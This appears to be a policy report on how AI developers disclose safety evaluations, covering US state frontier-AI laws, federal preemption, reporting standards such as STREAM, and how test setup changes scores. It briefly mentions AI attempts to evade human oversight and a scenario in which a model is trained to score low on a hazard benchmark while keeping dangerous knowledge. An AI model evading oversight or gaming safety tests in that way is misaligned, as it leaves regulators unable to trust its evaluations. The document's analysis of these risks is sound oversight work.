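| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
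| Facts from every frontier developer | Seven | The same seven | The same seven |
| Summaries from large developers | Four | The same four | The same four, in machine-readable form |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | California's wording |
| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Same as New York |
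| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Company ownership and contacts | No filing | Filing every two years | Filing every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year; the developer publishes a redacted report |
| State power to add reporting items | None for transparency reports | Yes, by regulation | None for transparency reports |

New York's power to add items is probably the most important of these differences. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. It may make rules and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The bill's examples concern incidents and the frameworks, but it doesn't limit the office to those. The office could therefore prescribe a form for evaluation results that includes a version identifier and the number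 of attempts, without new legislation. Its staff would need the expertise to write such a form, and developers would very likely contest a demanding one.

Illinois requires the four summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law keeps this rule. The bill doesn't define "machine-readable" or supply a common set of labels, so Company A could plausibly comply by saving its paragraph as a text file. A computer could read the sentence saying that the model had not reached any threshold, but it would have no score to compare with other companies' scores. The rule will be much more useful if the state or a standards body publishes a schema, which is a fixed list of named entries with a set type of answer for each.

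In Illinois, from 2028, an independent auditor must report each year on whether a large developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, where it departed from them, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor must also describe its method and the information it reviewed. The audit could catch a summary that contradicts the company's own records, but it would do little about one that is accurate and vague.

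Illinois's duty to publish a transparency report appears to begin when the law takes effect in January 2027, because the law sets no later date for it. But the summaries in those reports cover assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028. This will hardly matter in practice, because the same companies already need a framework in California.

The ownership filing is the only part of these laws that resembles an official form. New York and Illinois both require large developers to submit a statement listing their business names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. In each state, an agency decides the statement's layout and may require further information. As enacted, the two laws will therefore make these business details easier to compare across companies than their test results.

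The laws overlap so much that a developer can write one report for all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national compliance standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that follow the same approach, and sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. If that is right, American states are converging on requiring developers to describe their methods, but have not yet agreed on any facts that developers must report about a test.

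### California's training-data law

An older California law, AB 2013, covers disclosure of training data. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers to post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, according to CalMatters' digest of the legislation. It has no threshold for computing power, so it applies to many companies that SB 53 doesn't. The documentation is a "high-level summary" with twelve listed items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Several items have a yes-or-no answer, which makes AB 2013 more like a form than SB 53, though developers may give the number of data points as a general range. None of the twelve items covers evaluation.

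### The White House and the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, to open a proceeding to consider a national standard for what developers must disclose about their AI models. Such a standard would override conflicting state laws. The next day the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, said the agency would open the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*).

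The main objection is that the FCC has no authority over AI models. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FCC's express power to override state law is limited and comes from Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it set aside state rules that prevent a company from providing a "telecommunications service". A duty to publish a summary of a model's risk assessments doesn't obviously prevent that, and the order doesn't explain the connection. The order also can't override state law by itself, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorised. Developers must keep complying with the state laws until a court strikes them down.

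The FCC had raised the subject a few months before the order, in two notices about removing obstacles to wired and wireless networks. In the wireless notice, quoted by Regulatory Oversight, the agency asked the public to "provide legal theories" on how it had authority to override state AI rules, which suggests it was unsure of that authority. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general answered the wired notice, arguing that AI is an information service, which the FCC cannot regulate, and that the FCC's question was too vague to support any action (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed similar objections to both notices. These comments concern the earlier notices, but the argument about authority would apply equally to a disclosure standard.

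The order has not yet produced a federal standard that developers must follow. Merken and Scarcella found in September 2026 that the United States still had no broad legal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating the issue in early December.

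The order has two other parts that could affect disclosure. One directed the Federal Trade Commission to address state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC proposed a policy statement and took comments until the end of July 2026. A transparency report doesn't change a model's outputs, so SB 53 and laws modeled on it seem safe from that argument. The other, more important part directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. American courts have generally been more tolerant of rules that make companies state plain, uncontroversial facts than of rules that make them express opinions. A state worried about a challenge would therefore have some reason to require a version number or a score rather than a written assessment of how dangerous the company thinks its model is.

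A national standard could improve on the state laws by including the precise fields they left out. The case for overriding the states is weaker, at least for frontier models. The three states with frontier laws require the same seven facts and the same four summaries, so these laws are not the "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that the order describes. A "minimally burdensome" federal list could easily require less than they do.

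### Proposals in Congress

Congress has twice declined to block state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and Congress later left a similar measure out of its annual defence bill, according to Ropes & Gray. The main proposals of late 2026 would add federal oversight and leave stronger state laws in place.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. That would change who receives the information, because a regulator needs test results, or access to the model to run its own tests, to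 decide whether to block it. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to make its case to officials and get their approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably look at test records directly and depend less on developers' summaries. The FRONTIER Act is milder, as it sets no binding federal safety standards.

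These bills would mainly give the government access and control, and a buyer or outside researcher might learn little more than under the state laws. A different bill, which Merken and Scarcella describe, would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if nobody was hurt. That would fill the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

### South Korea and China

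South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with a very large amount of computation must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Unlike California's law, the act doesn't require them to publish these results. It resembles California's in its lack of detail, since it doesn't list the tests developers must run or the facts they must give about each one. For "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as health care and lending, companies must have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training, as far as this is technically feasible.

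China has come closest to prescribing an evaluation. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, which China has since turned into a national standard, sets out what to test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, most of which concern forbidden content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Regulators publish the names of the approved services and their filing numbers, but not the scores. Because each company writes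 its own question bank, comparing scores between companies would not show which model was safer.

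## Which facts does a reader need to interpret an evaluation, and how often are they published?

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what the test contained, which version of the model was tested, how the testers ran the test, how far chance could have moved the result, and what to compare it with. Developers publish scores far more often than they publish these facts. Nobody has a complete record of what developers disclose, but three studies each measured part of it and found large gaps.

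### One score and its possible meanings

Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly answered 60 of 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses, and that experts averaged 55. Most readers would conclude that the model is better than the experts at answering such questions.

The number of questions already casts doubt on that. The 100 questions are a sample of the many that the test's designers could have written, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different score. For a proportion p correct out of n questions, the usual 95% interval is

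p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Here that gives 60% plus or minus 9.6 points, or roughly 50% to 70%. The experts' 55% is well inside this range, so the test doesn't show that the model is ahead. Shrinking the margin to the five points that separate the two scores would take about 370 questions, and a reliable comparison would take more because the experts' average is also uncertain. Readers can't do this calculation if the developer gives only the percentage.

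The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose one developer gives its model a single try at each task, while another allows ten tries and counts the task as solved if any of them works. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task in one attempt has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are legitimate. Someone using a model to write attack code can run every attempt and keep the one that works, so the higher figure is closer to that person's chances. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to a patient who follows a model's medical advice, because the patient usually gets only one attempt.

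Readers can't convert between a model's single-attempt and ten-attempt success rates, because the calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to solve every task. A model that averages 20% because it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest will still score 20% with ten attempts. The developer therefore has to report both rates, or at least the results for each task.

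Other missing facts can change what the score means just as much. Each of these examples adds one invented fact to the original result of 60 out of 100.

| Missing fact | Suppose that | What the score of 60 then means |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Each question offered four choices | The model knew about 47 answers and guessed about 13 more |
| Overlap with training data | The model had seen 20 of the questions in training and got all 20 right | It scored 40 out of 80, or 50%, on questions that were new to it |
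| Safeguards | The model refused 25 questions and the graders marked refusals as wrong | It got 80% of the questions it answered |
| Who the experts were | They were biologists from other fields, working without reference books | The model may be well behind a virologist with a search engine |
| Threshold | The company had decided beforehand that 50 would delay the release | The model passed the company's own danger line by ten points |

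Some of these facts make the model look weaker, and others make it look more capable or more dangerous. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a score of 60 overstates or understates what the model can do.

### A 30-point difference from the setup alone

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one setup and 100% in another, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The benchmark tests a model on unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal.

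The two setups use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test by showing it each new screen and passing back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous version of the model, explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

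The effect was larger with the older GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. It scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness, and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model in the adapted harness beat its own maximum-effort score in the Standard harness by 34 points, and the run cost less. A reader who knew only the model and the benchmark could not tell where between 17.5% and 99.9% the score would fall.

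According to ARC Prize, the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both are reasonable things to measure, but the adapted result probably matters more to a customer who will use the model through OpenAI's own service, or to an official who wants to know the most a model can do.

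Comparing the two kinds of score directly can mislead readers. Press reports widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but the first score came from the adapted harness and the second from the Standard one, as the technology news site TNW explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW had itself published the comparison without that caveat. With both models in the Standard harness, the comparison would have been 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement but a smaller one. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that changing the harness to retain the model's reasoning and condense long conversations had tripled GPT-5.6's score.

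ARC Prize has since promised to publish both scores on its leaderboard and label the conditions. But a results table on its own site has no column for the harness, so GPT-6's 99.95% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% still appear together in the ARC-AGI-3 column. Adding a harness column would prevent readers from mistaking the two scores for results obtained under the same conditions.

The comparison with people also depends on how the human baseline is defined. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that Astra, in the adapted harness, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes everyone who failed, so the baseline probably represents better players than the median participant. Readers can't tell this from the phrase "human baseline" alone.

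### What STREAM requires

Several groups have tried to list the facts that readers need. The most detailed list for dangerous-capability tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025), a voluntary reporting standard. It has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The team, mainly from research organisations that study or test advanced AI, consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

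| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability tested and the threat it bears on; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer | A score says nothing about risk until the reader knows who might misuse the ability and how |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions; who wrote and checked the answers; who or what did the grading | The format affects difficulty, and a faulty answer key or a poor grader changes the score |
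| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact versions tested; active safeguards; techniques used to draw out the model's best performance | A low score may reflect a weak model or a weak effort to test it |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | A single number hides both chance and the effect of the setup |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions; or another comparison, and why there are no human scores | "Above human average" means little until the reader knows which humans |
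| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions about risk; what evidence would overturn them; forecasts; time allowed for interpreting the results; notable disagreements | Readers can judge whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence |

No single test is subject to all 28 criteria. Three concern human graders and three concern automated ones, and none of these six applies to a multiple-choice test. The criterion on explaining why human scores are missing doesn't apply to a developer that reports them.

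The second group is large because small choices in a test's design can have large effects on its results. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which models' scores on multiple-choice questions correlated poorly with their scores on open-ended ones. Multiple-choice questions can also contain accidental clues to the right answer. An AI model used as a grader may favour answers from models in its own family, so a developer has to name the grader. Even "accuracy" can be ambiguous, since one tester may demand an exact match with the answer key and another may accept a close one.

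For each criterion, a developer earns half a point for supplying the "minimum" and a whole point for also supplying the "full credit" details. On agreement between human graders, for example, the minimum is a statement of whether they largely agreed. Full credit normally requires a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement after allowing for chance. A specialist can assess an alpha of 0.81, but a reader can do little with the statement that graders largely agreed.

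To meet the model version criterion at the minimum level, the developer must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and how complete each version's safeguards were. If it tested only earlier or alternative versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how their abilities differ from those of the released model. An identifier alone shows that two versions differ, but not whether the difference matters. The estimate can be a brief description in words because there is no established method for making it.

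A version of a model without safeguards doesn't always show the most the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues found that versions with safeguards sometimes score higher, perhaps because the extra training that makes a model willing to answer anything also damages some of its abilities. This finding strengthens Bowen and colleagues' case for reporting results for both versions.

The criterion on thresholds is probably the most demanding in the first group. To get full credit for a test that matters to the safety assessment, the developer must state which score ranges would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it set them before or after running the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores lower probably lacks expert-level skill, because answering such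 questions is much easier than helping with real experiments. A model that scores higher may or may not have the skill, so the developer would have to test further. A reader who saw only a score of 70% would not know that the test is much better at ruling the danger out than at establishing it.

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer that never checked its automated grader against human experts can still earn full credit on that criterion by saying so and briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. It makes sense to grade reporting separately, because experts disagree about what makes a good test and can hardly settle the matter without knowing what the tests were. The danger is that a company will advertise a high STREAM score as though it were a safety rating.

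The information must also appear in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for human expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. This is slightly more work for the developer, but readers don't have to gather the evidence from several papers. Developers may instead give hazardous details to an independent body that vouches for them.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to write criteria that different reviewers would apply the same way. They asked for particulars, such as the question writers' experience in the field, rather than vaguer information like how the developer built the test. Before finishing the standard, they had five people score two recent model reports and used the feedback to clarify the wording.

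### Three of the more detailed model reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had issued these reports between April and June 2025. For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately, and all three authors then met to resolve disagreements. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

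No evaluation came close to meeting every criterion. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best-documented evaluation in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

The reports met more of the criteria collectively than individually. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully satisfied by at least one evaluation, and another eight were partly satisfied by at least one. For instance, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems, but left out the human scores. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but not the intervals. Each company could have improved its report by including a kind of information that a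 competitor already published, so secrecy can't explain most of these omissions.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these:

- an example question from the test
- full details of how the testers elicited the model's abilities
- concrete conditions under which the company would accept that its conclusion was wrong

These omissions probably have different causes. A developer can supply an example question in a few minutes and redact anything dangerous. Full elicitation details take longer to write up and may reveal techniques that a company considers valuable. The last item takes almost no time to write, but outsiders can later hold the company to the standard it sets.

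One of the paper's three case studies is OpenAI's o3 report, which gave Virology Capabilities Test scores from an easier format in which the model picks one right answer. Both o3 and OpenAI's older o1 scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model has to identify every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The 59% may have been about as high as models could get in the easier format. The problem was mainly that OpenAI didn't explain what its choice of format implied, rather than concealment, since OpenAI did disclose the format and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards.

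Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, which gave a much more striking result. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

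Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan several steps, which would be much more worrying. The small number of questions also makes the results imprecise. At a score of about 60%, the 95% interval is about 17 points either way.

These grades are good evidence about the three reports but weaker evidence about the industry. The graders all helped write STREAM, and they concede that applying it took some subjective judgment. The companies issued their reports before the standard existed, so they weren't trying to meet it, and they may report more now. But Reed and colleagues deliberately chose detailed reports. Some other companies had published no report for their leading model, or too little about these tests to compare with the standard, so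 typical practice in 2025 was probably worse than the grades suggest.

The EU's Code of Practice requires sample outputs and elicitation details, which may since have narrowed the gap, but these go to the AI Office and not to the public.

### What a hundred thousand results leave out

*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, covers far more results in much less depth. The project collected 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. It then checked them against a schema of 28 fields, drawn from a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice and refined through interviews with evaluators, engineers and people working on policy. (STREAM's 28 criteria are a different list, and the matching number is a coincidence.)

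The project first had to work out which model and benchmark each result referred to. One source may call a model "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and another "OpenAI GPT-4". Benchmark names are just as ambiguous. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% "on MATH" refers to its accuracy on MATH-500, one of a family of related tests, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Two people could honestly report different scores "on MATH" because they ran different tests.

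The project's best-known finding is that, of 50,461 distinct combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic fact needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the project looked for only two settings: the maximum length of the model's output and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The first was missing from 95.6% of all entries and the second from 93.9%. An entry with both settings could still lack the random seed and the hardware. For tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps, the project also looked for an evaluation plan and the limits on each run, but found neither in any entry.

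Most of these entries seem to come from leaderboards and outside evaluators. Developers were the only source for about 15% of entries for tests of multi-step tasks, the highest share of any category, and for under 1% in safety testing. The 96.5% figure therefore mainly reflects reporting by leaderboards and outside evaluators, so a law that binds only developers would leave most of these blanks unfilled.

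The project compared the two groups directly on 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. On average, developers' entries filled 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields, against 16.6% for outside evaluators. This supports the case for requiring developers to report such facts, but the pairs are a tiny part of the corpus. Part of the difference may also come from how each group's results reached the database. The project imported many results through converters for three evaluation tools, and such tools can record their settings automatically, whereas developers more often report scores in documents written for people to read.

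The figure for benchmark documentation needs more caution because it is a poor measure of how well benchmark designers document their work. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the schema filled in, or three of 28 fields. For facts about how a benchmark works, such as its purpose and limitations, the project relied on cards that another tool had generated from published papers and online repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card, so the median benchmark almost certainly had none, and its facts could be missing from the database even if its designers had documented them carefully in a paper. One of the fields that nobody filled in, which records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, was also specific to the project and open only to voluntary entries.

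The same limitation applies to the whole corpus. A developer may have published a fact that is missing from the records the project collected. For example, a temperature setting in the appendix of a model report counts as missing unless somebody entered it in the database. The corpus also overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models. Still, a buyer who wants to compare 20 models will probably use a leaderboard or a database rather than read 20 appendices, and would miss any fact that wasn't entered there.

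Readers can rarely check one report against another either. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. The project also examined 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. The scores differed by more than its 5% threshold in 94 of them. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't depend on the number of questions, and two runs of a short test can easily differ by that much. Others presumably come from differences in setup like those on ARC-AGI-3. Readers usually can't tell which explanation applies because so many settings are missing from the reports.

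### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual ranking, scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses enough. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

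The fall from 2024 exaggerates how much disclosure worsened. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and added four companies they had never scored before, all of which did poorly. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page. The researchers had to gather the facts themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. But some of the decline was real, since a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computation and energy used in training for the 2024 edition but not for 2025.

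The overall score is a poor measure of disclosure about evaluations, because only about a tenth of the indicators concern them. The rest cover subjects such as training data, energy use and terms of service. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluation results for both capabilities and risks, but many don't give enough detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before its release. These findings agree with what Reed and colleagues found in three reports, and they cover more companies.

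None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. In the virology example, excluding the 20 questions the model had already seen lowered its score from 60% to 50%. Readers could not make that correction for any of the companies' leading models. The indicator requires companies to measure the overlap as well as publish it, so some may not know how large it is. STREAM's checklist has no separate criterion for this overlap.

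Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to post-release factors, such as clearer usage policies, rather than better reporting of tests. The Code was only a few months old, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign it, so the comparison can't show whether the Code had any effect.

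## How far should the fields be standardised?

Regulators have much stronger reason to standardise how developers describe a test than which tests they run. A tightly standardised field has a set definition, unit and format, so two developers with the same facts would write the same thing. With a loose field, such as California's "results of those assessments", they could write quite different things and both comply. Most of the facts missing from published evaluations, such as the version tested and the number of attempts, would fit tight fields. The choice of tests is harder to settle in advance, because suitable tests vary with the risk and go out of date quickly.

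NIST AI 300-1, the July 2026 draft by Amironesei and Dunietz, is the most developed attempt to combine the two approaches. Its base template is very small, and anyone may add stricter requirements for a particular sector or level of risk. The structure is sensible, but a developer can conform to the draft without publishing any test results.

### The case for tight fields

Tightly specified fields make scores comparable. A field that requires a single-attempt score, for example, keeps a buyer from comparing one developer's single-attempt score with another's ten-attempt score. Developers can report the ten-attempt score in a second field.

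Standardised fields also make gaps visible. Anyone can see a field marked "withheld", but a reader of a narrative report has to know enough about testing to notice that the developer never stated the number of attempts.

Software can read fixed fields easily, so an official who wants to know which of this year's models were tested without safeguards could get the answer in seconds from a yes-or-no field. This argument is weaker than it was a few years ago, because a language model can now read a hundred reports cheaply and build a table of the answers. But it can't recover a number that the developer left out, and it has to guess where the text is ambiguous. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend publishing documentation in both human-readable and machine-readable form. Where developers can't fully structure the content, they can still put free text under a machine-readable label such as "evaluation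 results".

Finally, precisely defined fields make compliance easy to judge. An official can check whether a number is there, and so can the company's own lawyer on the day of release. The dispute over whether OpenAI broke California's law with GPT-5.3-Codex depended on ambiguous wording that the company had written itself, and a precise requirement would have left less to argue about. Standard fields also help smaller developers. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), the plan that preceded the July draft, points out that a standard helps organisations that can't afford to develop their own templates.

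### The case for loose fields

Different risks need different tests, and a form that suits one test may be useless for another. Fields for the number of questions and the answer key suit a multiple-choice benchmark, but not an expert's week-long attempt to talk a model into giving dangerous advice. For a trial that compares novices working with and without a model, the form needs to cover how the researchers recruited the participants and how long the participants worked. A single form with fields for all these tests would be mostly blank for any one of them.

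Named benchmarks also go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 show. Once every leading model scores near the maximum, a law that still requires the score costs developers money and gives readers almost no useful information.

Standardisation also runs into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for doing well on it. A team with a release deadline will put its effort into the tests on the official list. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, notes that one common safety benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, was built to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. If a law named this benchmark, a developer could train its model to forget the material in the questions and report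 a reassuringly low score, even though the model kept dangerous knowledge that the questions don't cover.

A developer can also fill in a field without giving readers any useful information. For example, "Elicitation: standard prompting methods" completes the field without identifying the methods. Better definitions help, such as STREAM's separate levels for minimum and full credit, but a developer that wants to avoid disclosure can usually find an uninformative answer that fits the format.

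The first three of these objections are strong against a law that names tests, but much weaker against one that standardises how developers describe whatever tests they run. A field such as "number of attempts" won't saturate, and a developer can't train a model to do well on it. The developer can still choose a flattering number, but readers will know what it chose. The complaint about empty answers is an argument for narrower questions, at least where they exist.

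### When precision written in advance pays

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, helps with deciding how much to settle in advance by separating legal commands according to when they get their content. Lawmakers settle the content of a "rule", such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, before anyone acts, while a court or agency settles the content of a "standard", such as a duty to drive carefully, afterwards. (This does not mean a technical standard like NIST's.) Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to determine the right speed for the road. Standards take more work to use, because every driver, and later every judge, has to decide what careful driving is.

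The regulator pays the cost of writing once, while the saving recurs with each use. Precision therefore pays when it covers many similar cases and the right answer changes slowly. As a rough formula, a precise field is worth writing if

s × n × T > F,

where F is the extra cost of writing it precisely, s is the saving each time somebody uses it, n is the number of uses per year, and T is the number of years before it goes out of date.

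Suppose an agency spends 400 hours of staff work and consultation defining "number of attempts", and the definition saves two hours for every evaluation that developers report. With 300 evaluations a year, the definition saves as many hours as it took within eight months, and it could last a decade. Now suppose the agency spends another 400 hours choosing a virology benchmark and settling how to score it. If developers report 30 scores a year and the benchmark lasts two years, saving two hours per score adds up to only 120 hours.

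These figures are invented, and counting only staff hours leaves out the largest possible benefit, which is that a comparable score could lead an official to delay a dangerous model. That would be worth far more than 400 hours. But a benchmark can't help officials identify such a model once every model scores 98% on it, so a short useful life is a strong reason against requiring a named test, even when the benefit is large.

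Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. For example, an engineer who knows that the law requires the number of attempts will log it during the test. If the law asks only for a "summary", and a court decides two years later that this should have included the number of attempts, the company may no longer have it.

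A later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), separates the question of when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A short command, such as "State the number of attempts", can leave nothing to settle later. The EU's Code of Practice has pages of detail about evaluations, but the AI Office still has to decide what counts as "state of the art". A regulator can therefore be precise without writing a long form.

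Actual fields come out very differently on this test.

| Field | How similar are the cases? | How fast does the right answer change? | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version tested | Every evaluation has one | Slowly | The whole field |
| Number of questions and attempts | Similar for nearly all scored tests | Slowly | The whole field, for scored tests |
| Test setup, such as tools and reasoning effort | Similar within one type of test | Within a year or two | A short list that an agency updates, with space for anything else |
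| Score on a named benchmark | Identical while the benchmark lasts | Often within two years | How to report a score; the benchmark's name only with an expiry date |
| Findings from expert attempts to break the model | Each exercise differs | With new models and methods | Who tested, for how long and with what access; the findings stay in prose |
| Why the company considered the risk acceptable | Few cases, all different | With each major model | A duty to answer, and the name of whoever made the decision |

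The test setup is the hardest field to standardise. A list of settings written in 2023 would probably have included temperature, but would have been less likely to include whether the software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. That setting helps explain why GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed so much between setups. A list is still useful because most of its entries will apply to most tests, but someone has to keep it up to date. Banking regulators face a similar mix, and use fixed templates for some disclosures and flexible ones for others.

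### Which evaluations fit a form

Ho and Berg's review of what eight AI companies had published about biological risk by June 2025 shows that some evaluations fit fixed fields better than others. Benchmarks, which they defined as tests made up of closed-ended questions with automatic grading, accounted for about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg concluded that benchmarks were the only evaluations that readers could easily compare in numbers, over time and between companies. Benchmarks were also the only ones whose results readers could clearly interpret, because they usually came with example questions.

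Two of the three benchmarks that companies used most often were largely saturated. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists with internet access had averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. On most of the biology benchmarks in the review, AI systems had gone from below expert level in early 2023 to well above it in about two years.

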